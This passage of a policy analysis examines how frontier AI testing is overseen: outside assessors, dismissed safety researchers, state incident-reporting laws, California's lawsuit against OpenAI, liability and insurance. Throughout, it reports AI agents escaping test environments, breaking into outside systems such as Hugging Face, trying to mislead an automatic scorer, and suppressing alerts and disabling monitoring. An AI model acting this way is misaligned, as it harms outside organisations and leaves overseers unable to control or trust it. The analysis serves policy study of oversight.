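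Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and praised the choice of assessors, but pointed out that none of the four assessors checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This omission matters most for risk-taking. Apollo, METR and Transluce will study how models behave and how well OpenAI's tests and monitors detect misbehaviour. Nobody is assigned to check whether staff obey the new rule to pause a run within 30 minutes of a severe alert, although a failure to stop a run prolonged the September escape.

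OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time and help establish good practice. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The reply is partly fair. A company that opened every message and every set of weights to outsiders would take real security risks, and starting with small pilots is a reasonable way to learn what works. Anthropic agrees that standards are missing. But OpenAI could have built on METR's proposal, the assurance levels published in January and AEF-1. Missing standards also cannot explain why the September promise was so much broader than the November agreements. A better sign of OpenAI's intentions will be whether the larger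 Transluce assessment planned for early 2027 includes the access that OpenAI refuses in the pilot.

### Three dismissals and the willingness to talk

Before the agreements were complete, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They made their case public about a week later, on 8 October. Balesni and Korbak had both helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside review by METR and Redwood Research.

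Both men link their dismissal to that kind of contact. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Korbak said the company had objected verbally to how he communicated with METR, without giving details. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that "talking to METR was my job". But he believes the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

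Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed this access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards. All three consider the stated reasons a pretext.

OpenAI denies this. In a 9 October statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It referred to a breach of trust beyond what the three had described, and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

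The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, and the three researchers have an interest in how people see their departure. A company is entitled to punish the theft of secrets, and it may be unable to describe a breach without making it worse. But OpenAI could have given the researchers written reasons in private, and Korbak says he received none.

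Other employees will react less to the true reason the company's liaison with METR lost his job than to what they believe the reason was. An engineer who saw it happen may decide to answer assessors' questions briefly and volunteer nothing. The three researchers warned that their former colleagues were already afraid to speak. If employees do hold back, assessors will learn less from the same number of interviews, and managers who approve risky tests will have less reason to worry about what staff might mention. Clear written rules on what employees may tell a particular assessor would help, as would the legal protection some jurisdictions give staff.

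Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. METR was still among the four assessors named in November, but with a smaller task than it wanted.

### The White House accord

Everything Anthropic and OpenAI have offered is voluntary, and so is the main federal arrangement. On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (called xAI in other sources) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NDTV Profit reported that the accord has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding.

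The accord may still have had some influence. OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. For companies that had admitted few outsiders before, a public promise to the president makes refusing all assessors more embarrassing. But each developer can still choose a friendly assessor and a narrow subject. The accord sets no legal penalty for a bad finding, so the finding's effect depends on the company's managers and on how much publicity it gets.

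### Licensed verifiers and state audit laws

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that was before Congress in August 2026, would create licensed Independent Verification Organisations to judge whether a developer's safety framework, its written plan for managing severe risks, keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds. Freedman and Hadfield, who support the bill, argue that it would build up expertise outside the AI companies and make independent verification a profession. Freedman's nonprofit, Fathom, has campaigned for such bodies.

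Licensing would prevent developers from hiring assessors that fail to meet the official standard, but developers might still choose among those that meet it. Freedman and Hadfield describe a market for verification, and in most markets the customer picks the supplier. Gujarat's pollution auditors also needed licences, but they still pleased the factories that hired them. The threat of losing a licence would work better if a public body regularly repeated some of the assessors' work. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation.

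The California bill SB 813 is based on a similar idea. As introduced in 2025, it would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would help a developer defend itself against claims for injury or damage. A developer that lost its certificate over a bad finding would lose this legal protection. Developers would also have more reason to prefer lenient certifiers, so the attorney general would need to watch the certifiers closely.

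California's AB 1405, introduced the same year, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out certain audits and give the public a way to report auditor misconduct. A public register would make it easier to spot auditors with a record of bad work, but developers would still choose their own auditors from it. The bill as introduced also did not specify what a developer must do after failing an audit. Both California measures may have changed since their introduction.

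Mandatory audits, the approach associated with Illinois SB 315, would address a different weakness, which is that developers can choose to have no assessor at all. This matters most for companies that currently disclose very little. But developers would still select their own assessors unless the law gave that decision to a regulator or another body they don't control.

A law would also have to attach a consequence to the assessor's finding before it could change a developer's decision about a risky test. For example, a regulator could require a developer to keep agents offline until an assessor confirmed that engineers had closed the known ways out of a test environment. Skipping the check would then delay the developer even if no agent ever escaped, and the assessor would not have to wait for the company's managers to agree.

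## Incident reports, protection for staff and lawsuits

Embedded assessors see what a developer agrees to show them. Governments can also learn about failures by requiring developers to report them, protecting employees who speak up, and suing, which lets governments demand documents. These measures make a developer more careful only if they apply to the failures its tests might cause. The new state laws mostly require a report only after an injury or very large damage, and no injuries have been reported from the AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026.

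### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it covers models that nobody outside the company has used. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

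Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.
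- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they choose another "reasonable schedule". A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law's penalty clause does not mention them.

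New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that align it more closely with California's SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the changes also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

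The European Union's AI Act requires companies that put the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two to 15 days. The EU can fine a company a share of its worldwide revenue.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
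| What must be reported | Death or injury after weight theft or loss of control, catastrophic harm, some deception by models | A list that the amendment brought closer to California's | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Two to 15 days under the code, five for a cybersecurity breach |
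| Internal use and research | Covered, including models still in training | Large developers must summarise risks from internal use | The Act largely exempts research and testing before release. The code covers a model's whole life |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
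| Is a breach during testing that injures nobody reportable? | Usually not | Probably not | Probably, if the model is on the market. Doubtful for a research model |

### A break-in that injures nobody

The July breach of Hugging Face shows how narrow California's list is. Nobody was killed or injured, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion, so only the rule on deception could apply. The agents did try to mislead the automatic scorer, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive its human reviewers. OpenAI could argue that the scorer only marks answers and isn't one of its controls. A regulator could reply that the exception for tests designed to provoke deception doesn't cover a hacking test. The regulator would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe.

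A later case may fit better. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California notes in its lawsuit that OpenAI reported in early October that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did this deceptively during ordinary work, the developer might have to report it even though it harmed nobody. The rule on deception would not apply if the agent did it openly or by accident.

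Another large gap in the list concerns stolen model weights. Under SB 53, a developer does not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident until it leads to death or injury, when a warning would be of little use. The part of the law that protects employees uses a broader definition, which also counts thefts that only damage property. The legislature could have covered more thefts by using that definition for developers' reports, but didn't.

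New York's original law covered more. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists events that counted as incidents if they suggested a model could cause critical harm, including a critical failure of technical controls and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. An escape from a test environment could easily have qualified. The amendment replaced that text and, according to Pozza and colleagues, brought some key definitions into line with California's. If the definition of an incident is among them, New York will receive reports sooner than California does, but about the same small group of events.

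In the EU, whether a company must report an incident depends on which model was involved. The AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The July tests involved both GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market, and an unreleased research model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a company that follows the code would probably have to report a serious cyberattack within five days. For the research model, the company could argue that the Act does not apply, even though that model carried out most of the attack.

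Broader wording could have required OpenAI to report earlier in the summer. A team at OpenAI noticed in late May that agents had reached the internet. If California had required a report whenever an agent gained unauthorised access to the internet, and had treated that team's knowledge as the company's, the report would have been due around the middle of June. That was about two weeks before the network scan that OpenAI's responders let continue. Writing the report might also have forced the team and the responders to compare what they knew. It is much less certain that a state emergency office would have understood the report and acted on it in time.

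A very broad rule would have drawbacks too, because agents misbehave often and an office that received every case would struggle to find the serious ones. A reasonable rule would require a report only when an agent gets unauthorised access to a system outside the developer's control, or comes close to doing so. That would include the escape in May but not the OpenAI model's attempt to end processes on its own machine, which threatened only the company's work.

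### What a confidential report changes

An incident report in California can be very short. It must give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that anonymises and combines the information in them.

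Confidentiality protects security details that could help an attacker. It also means that customers, investors and competitors may never learn which developer had the failure, so the developer's reputation suffers less than it would from a public report. SB 53 does not require the developer to tell the victim, although data breach laws may. If an AI agent damaged a small organisation's website, the organisation might not know the cause even though a state office had the explanation.

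Reports therefore affect a developer mainly through how officials respond. The office must review each report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature, federal authorities or other state agencies, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop a test. The reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that seldom searches its logs will have fewer incidents to report. This adds to the risk that disclosure duties discourage testing.

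### What employees know and whom they can tell

An outside test shows only how a model behaves under test conditions, so it cannot reveal that a manager waived a check, that staff left a suspicious run going overnight, or that somebody raised the threshold for an alarm because it went off too often. Employees see these decisions, sometimes before any harm occurs. At Uber, for example, staff knew the company had removed the second operator from its test cars, which no crash report would have revealed.

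SB 53 gives special protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That should cover a safety researcher or someone who responds to security alerts, but it may not cover an engineer who trains models and notices something odd in the logs. The law also refers only to employees, so it seems to leave out contractors, such as the one who accidentally connected an Anthropic test environment to the internet.

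These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside assessors. An employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. The employee is still protected if that belief turns out to be wrong.

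The test of danger would often be hard to meet before an accident. An engineer who sees agents scanning a network would need grounds for thinking that more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property, could be at risk. Reporting a violation may be easier, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. An employee who learns that the company skipped a precaution promised in its framework can report the broken promise without proving that it was dangerous. But this also gives developers a reason to promise little and write vaguely.

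California's general law protects other employees who report suspected lawbreaking, including violations of SB 53. Large developers must also give the covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, with monthly updates on what the company has done. Officers and directors must see these reports at least quarterly, except any that accuse them. Anonymity is hard to keep in practice. If only four people knew about an alert, a detailed report about it narrows the source to those four.

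An employee who sues over retaliation must show that a protected report probably contributed to the developer's action against them. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief before the case is decided, and must consider whether the developer's conduct would make other employees afraid to speak up.

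The limits of SB 53's protection could matter in the dismissal of three safety researchers at OpenAI. The law's special protection does not cover reports to outside assessors, so it would not cover Tomek Korbak's contacts with METR. Korbak believes he was dismissed for his warning about monitoring agents' reasoning. That warning could be a protected report if he made it to his manager, was a covered employee and had reasonable cause to see a catastrophic danger. If it was protected, OpenAI, which says he broke rules on sensitive information, would have to prove that it would have dismissed him for that alone. The public evidence does not show how such a case would end.

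The final RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York's general labour law still protects workers who reasonably believe their employer is breaking the law or seriously endangering the public. EU whistleblower law covers reports of AI Act violations and extends to contractors and former workers, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe what they report is true.

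Even well-protected employees may not understand what they have seen. OpenAI's responders in June did not know what another team had noticed in May, so neither group had all the information. Protection also cannot restore a career quickly, or replace shares an employee expected to receive. It is too early to know how many more employees will speak up because of these laws.

### California's case against OpenAI

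California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, both much older than SB 53. These laws let the state challenge careless testing without first showing that a critical safety incident took place.

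A public nuisance harms a community or a considerable number of people. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the state's argument that unsafe testing led to unauthorised access to outside systems, and that the potential harm of such tests outweighs their social value. A court that accepted this argument could weigh the harm to outsiders in full, as society does in the earlier example of a careful and a quick test.

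The state will have to persuade the court that a risk spread across the internet is a nuisance, even though most of the people at risk have lost nothing so far. OpenAI can also argue that its tests are socially valuable, because it can't protect customers from its models without knowing how well they hack. The state has a good answer, which is that the tests may be valuable but OpenAI should not have run them without monitors, since monitors would not have lowered the models' scores.

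The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but knowingly removed protections and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. This claim concerns what OpenAI said as well as the damage its agents did, so it could succeed even if the state cannot show that a particular customer lost money. A company that says nothing about its safety measures is less exposed to such a claim, which is one reason to combine these lawsuits with a legal duty to publish a safety framework.

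OpenAI's technical report on the breach supports some of the factual allegations, confirming that the hacking tests ran without production safeguards and that staff had seen earlier signs of trouble. It does not establish that OpenAI "knowingly" endangered anyone, which is a claim about what its managers understood. The complaint also states that OpenAI said it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's account, alerts about its own computers led staff to the stolen credentials, although Hugging Face had announced the intrusion four days earlier.

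In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand it. He is right that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, since Anthropic's models also breached outside organisations. But carelessness is not lawful just because competitors are careless too, and the claim about misleading statements depends on what OpenAI itself told the public.

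International Business Times UK reported in November that no court had ruled on either claim. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter a few days after filing, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, but the newsletter added no evidence. For now, the accusations remain allegations, except for the facts that OpenAI or outside investigators have separately confirmed.

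### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to state investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents. If both figures are right and use the same definition, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of the incidents it knew of.

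The 80 losses of control may not all have been successful attacks, because the term could cover an agent that reached the internet and did nothing as well as one that broke into a company. The total can also differ from the number of organisations that OpenAI has informed about unauthorised activity (more than 100), because one incident can affect several organisations.

The figure of a third also doesn't measure the chance of being caught, because OpenAI disclosed some of the 27 incidents itself, after the Hugging Face breach had put it under scrutiny. Outsiders working alone would probably have found fewer. OpenAI may also have missed some incidents. Still, the figures suggest that a company can know about many failures that outsiders do not, even when it is publishing more than before.

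The state and OpenAI disagree about how cooperative the company has been. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reported that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively and will continue to. The lawsuit may resolve part of this dispute before any verdict, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over documents and its staff to testify under oath. That would give the state better access than most outside assessors have had. The public may see less, since courts can seal trade secrets and many cases settle.

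The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a letter from 15 states, including Texas and Florida. The letter demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect employees who report misconduct, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it can show that such testing is safe. The coalition says OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and privacy laws, but its letter is not a legal finding or order. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes lawsuits that eight states filed in October, which concern how ChatGPT treats children and other vulnerable users, not how OpenAI tests its models.

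### When a fine matters less than an order to stop

California is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If the court counted 80 incidents as violations by each of two defendants, the penalties could reach $400,000, far less than the $2 million that the careful test cost in the earlier example.

The total penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation, and could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements instead of incidents. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 misleading communications. OpenAI has a very large number of users, but the state would have to connect OpenAI's statements about internal testing to what those users saw, which is probably harder than it was with brochures for a medical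 product.

The fines in the reporting laws are also small relative to a frontier developer's revenue. A $1 million penalty is less than 18 hours of revenue for a company with $500 million a year, the minimum for a large developer in California. The leading developers have many times that revenue. At $20 billion a year, the same penalty is about 26 minutes of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3 per cent would be $600 million, or 11 days.

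The difference could affect whether a developer reports a failure. Suppose a report would cost it $5 million in lost business and extra scrutiny. With a $1 million penalty for hiding the failure, reporting would still be more expensive, even if the state were certain to find out. A $600 million fine would make reporting cheaper once the chance of discovery rose above about 0.8 per cent, if the regulator imposed the full amount. Developers may obey the law for other reasons, and a company caught hiding a failure usually loses more than the fine. Cruise paid about $2.1 million in fines for its handling of the 2023 crash, but losing its permits did it much more damage.

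For the same reason, the injunction may be the most important part of California's case. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models, and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. An order could require working monitors on every hacking test, or forbid such tests on any machine with a route to the internet. In a close race, a developer might fear a month's delay more than any of the state's fines. The company could also be punished for breaking the order even if no other agent escaped.

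To enforce such an order, the judge would need a technical expert to check compliance, such as an independent monitor with access to OpenAI's systems. A badly drafted order could also stop harmless experiments, or become outdated as soon as OpenAI redesigned its test environments. Even a well-drafted order would bind only OpenAI, so a competitor could continue doing what the court had forbidden.

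Loss of trust matters more than a fine when customers know about a failure and can leave. A bank that lets an AI agent work inside its network has good reason to care whether the developer can contain its own agents. Investors may react too. The Los Angeles Times reported that California had attracted $366 billion in venture capital for AI in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. At that scale, even a small loss of investor confidence would outweigh the penalties in SB 53. But customers and investors cannot respond to a failure described only in a confidential file, so small fines are weakest when the public never learns the developer's name.

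### Whether liability makes developers less candid

California got some of its evidence from OpenAI's own disclosures. According to the Associated Press, the complaint uses the company's October disclosure about agents disabling monitoring and a research report from a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. The count of more than 80 incidents also came from the company. Other developers' lawyers have surely noticed that a developer that had searched its logs less thoroughly and published nothing might look better in court.

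This is a serious objection, but it doesn't justify giving up liability. Without the threat of lawsuits, a developer would have less reason to prevent the next failure. There was not much candour without legal pressure either. OpenAI kept the May escapes private until the Hugging Face breach had drawn attention to the company. A better approach would leave developers better off reporting failures honestly than concealing them.

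*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system in which developers report safety information to government, including near misses. Only government would receive commercially sensitive details about how companies build their models. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers, but only to developers that contribute reports themselves. Companies would therefore get useful information in return for admitting a failure. If OpenAI had shared how its agents got out in May, other developers could have looked for the same flaws in their own test environments.

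The proposal would also fill a gap in existing records. Kolt and colleagues observe that the AI Incident Database, a public collection with more than 2,000 reports, covers tangible harms from AI systems already in use and leaves out near misses. They argue for a reporting system and describe its design but have not tried it out, so their expectation that reporting would deter developers from sacrificing safety for speed is untested. They want the agencies that receive reports to have technical expertise, strong security and independence, and acknowledge that governments would have to build much of this capacity.

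Since 1976, NASA has run a system through which pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report aviation safety problems in confidence. NASA removes the names before it shares what it has learned. The US aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports as evidence to punish people. It also waives the penalty for a violation if the person reported it within ten days, it was inadvertent, it did not involve a crime or an accident, and it was the person's first in five years.

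SB 53 adopts only part of this approach. It keeps reports confidential, but it does not bar the state from using a report against the developer that filed it, and the government office that receives reports may pass them on. A reporting system for AI that was closer to aviation's would send reports to a body with no power to punish, and would waive fines for accidental failures reported within days. It would not protect a developer that knew about a hazard and kept testing, or one that hid a failure. Victims would keep their right to compensation, and prosecutors could still use evidence they found independently.

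Such a system would be harder to run for AI. Hundreds of thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so a report without names reveals little about who wrote it. But there are only a dozen or so frontier AI developers, and a description of the test and the model may be enough to identify the company, and sometimes the team. Aviation's waiver also protects individuals whose licences are at stake, but the penalties for AI failures fall on companies. An engineer who reports a skipped check therefore needs protection from the employer more than from the regulator. A confidential system for AI would have to accept reports from employees without their managers' approval, and the law would have to protect employees who use it.

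## When one failure could cause very large harm

Reports, lawsuits and fines come after a failure. They make a developer more careful only if it expects to pay for the harm it does, and other developers can learn from the failure only if they still have the chance afterwards. A very large failure might meet neither condition, because the harm could cost more than the developer owns and might be impossible to undo.

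### A company that cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, used the term judgment-proof for people and firms that cannot pay in full the damages they owe. A firm is in this position if the damages exceed its assets and insurance combined.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer with assets of $500 billion wants to test a very capable agent. A careful test costs $100 million more than a quick one, but the quick test adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would cost other people $5 trillion. That extra risk costs other people $500 million on average, so the careful test is well worth the money. But the developer cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss from the extra risk is at most $50 million. It is therefore better off with the quick test, even if outsiders are certain to trace the disaster back to the developer.

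When failures were smaller, a government could change the developer's decision by raising the probability of detection or the penalty. Here, detection is already certain, and a bankrupt company cannot pay a larger penalty. The careful test would be cheaper for the developer only if the developer had more than $1 trillion at stake.

The threat of damages also gives the developer little reason to limit a disaster once it has begun. An emergency shutdown system that cut the harm from $5 trillion to $1 trillion would save other people an average of $400 million per quick test, but it would save the developer nothing because the company would be bankrupt either way.

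The problem is smaller if the law makes a developer pay only when it was careless. Suppose the careful test leads to disaster 2 times in 10,000 and the quick test 3 times. A careful developer would owe nothing, while one that ran the quick test would have an expected loss of $150 million, enough to make it choose the careful test. But a court would have to decide how much care the developer should have taken, and AI testing has few settled standards.

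Some of the $500 billion might also disappear before victims could claim it, because much of a technology company's value lies in its expected profits, which a disaster could wipe out. The owners would still fear that loss, but the lost value would not compensate victims. A company may also take more risk if it expects the government to rescue it (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*).

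### Harm that is too fast to stop or impossible to undo

An alarm during a test limits the harm only if someone can act before most of the damage occurs. OpenAI's run in September 2026 continued for about two hours after monitoring flagged the escape. The same delay could be much more serious if an agent were copying itself to other companies' computers.

Compensation works best for losses that money can replace, such as a damaged server. It does little for people who have died, and no court order can recall a pathogen that has spread. Experimenters need to prevent such harm because a penalty afterwards repairs very little of it.

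Developers also cannot use trial and error to learn from a disaster that must never happen even once. Aircraft, by contrast, became safer partly because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers changed later aircraft. Successful tests also provide little evidence about rare disasters. A developer would need about 30,000 harmless runs in a row before a 1 in 10,000 risk per run looked implausible.

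David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports before he left, thinks AI companies should operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he wants enough redundancy and slow planning that an occasional human error does not lead to disaster. He also expects a major loss of control over AI to do much more harm than a single nuclear meltdown. His prediction is an informed opinion, but nobody has seen such an event, so nobody can measure the harm it would do.

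### When rules have to come first

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine whether society should control a risk through lawsuits or rules that apply before harm occurs: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Lawsuits usually have an advantage over official oversight in AI because a developer knows its own models better than any official does. An official might forbid a useful test or overlook a dangerous one. Lawsuits can also be cheaper, since courts get involved only after something has gone wrong, while inspectors spend much of their time on tests that would have been harmless. But lawsuits deter poorly if the victim of a break-in never learns which company's agent was responsible, or if a company known to have caused a disaster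 cannot pay for the damage.

Shavell concluded that government should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. A related paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), found that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best, because regulators lack perfect information and some injurers escape lawsuits or cannot pay.

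A regulator might require every test of hacking ability to run offline. If a developer knew that its newest model was unusually good at escaping, the threat of lawsuits would still give it a reason to add precautions beyond those the rule required. The regulator could leave such details to the developer for most failures, but it would have to act before the test when the worst plausible harm was irreversible or exceeded what the developer could pay.

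This limits how much a government can expect from liability, since even a well-written standard would be weakest for the largest disasters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a policy framework proposed by a frontier developer, and describes liability for severe harm as the backstop that would attach consequences to the developer's other duties. It adds that the framework states this only as a single principle, which policymakers would have to turn into a workable standard.

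### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed using lawsuits to hold developers liable for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. If a smaller failure revealed that a developer had been running a much larger, uninsurable risk, a court would order punitive damages for that risk as well as compensation for the harm done.

Suppose the quick test also adds a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller failure, in which an agent breaks into another company and does $10 million of damage. The possible $5 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $500 million, but the developer expects to pay only $50 million of it. To make the developer bear the other $450 million, a court would have to charge it $45 billion for each smaller failure. The developer has $500 billion, so it could pay that. A charge of about $5 billion would be enough to change its decision.

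The proposal avoids much of the judgment-proof problem because the developer pays while it still has money. But it depends heavily on outsiders detecting smaller failures and tracing them to the developer. If they traced only one in ten, the charge would have to rise to $450 billion, nearly everything the developer owns. Outsiders would certainly notice a $5 trillion disaster, but they could easily miss a break-in or blame someone else for it.

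American courts would also find a $45 billion award hard to accept, because it would be 4,500 times the compensation and the Supreme Court generally accepts only single-digit multiples. Governments might have to set civil penalties by statute instead. Someone would still have to estimate how likely the larger disaster had been, and an estimate ten times too high would make the penalty ten times too high.

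OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face shows how hard that estimate could be to make. The agents found previously unknown flaws and cooperated in large numbers, which suggests that they could have caused more harm. But they were mainly trying to learn how an automatic scorer worked, and did not try to cause widespread damage. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether the breach revealed a serious risk of catastrophe.

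A near miss that harms nobody may not lead to a lawsuit, and some disasters may happen without a smaller failure first. A developer that expected to pay $45 billion for admitting a failure would also have a strong reason to hide it. Weil's proposal could still help with failures that outsiders can detect and that closely resemble a larger disaster, but it cannot replace precautions before the test.

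### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

A government could require developers to insure against harm they cannot pay for. The insurer would then have a financial reason to inspect the developers' tests. But insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the losses.

Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the insurer can see how careful the developer is. Suppose an insurer covered the whole $5 trillion. If it knew which test the developer was running, it would charge about $500 million more for the quick one, and the developer would choose the careful test. If it could not tell, it would charge the same for both, and the developer would have even less reason to be careful than without insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) likewise found that compulsory insurance tends to improve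 incentives when insurers can observe care and to weaken them when insurers cannot.

Insurance might therefore pay for some external monitoring, but it would not replace it. Trout describes how insurers can refuse cover to careless clients, charge them more, enforce private safety codes and fund safety research. He also reports opposing evidence that some insurers have underpriced cover to win customers, settled for superficial compliance, or encouraged clients to hide information.

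His analysis suggests that insurers can do the most good for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a product's customers, because those people cannot protect themselves by refusing to buy a dangerous product. Competition for market share and overconfident founders could also make AI developers too careless, which would give insurers more to correct.

Trout doubts that ordinary insurance would achieve this. He favours requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, in a way that encourages a few large developers to share one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. He thinks a broad requirement covering routine losses would be worse. He would also forbid pure captives, insurers owned by the company they cover, because the company would mostly be insuring itself. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could gain from more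 AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research.

A shared insurer would give each developer a reason to care about the others' safety. But the developers would be both its owners and its clients, and they might prefer lenient inspections. The insurer would also have to keep each company's test results from the others, to avoid speeding up the race between them.

Nuclear power is the best-known precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, US reactor operators must buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, every operator contributes to a shared fund. Together, these provide about $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability to roughly that amount and leaves Congress to deal with any larger loss.

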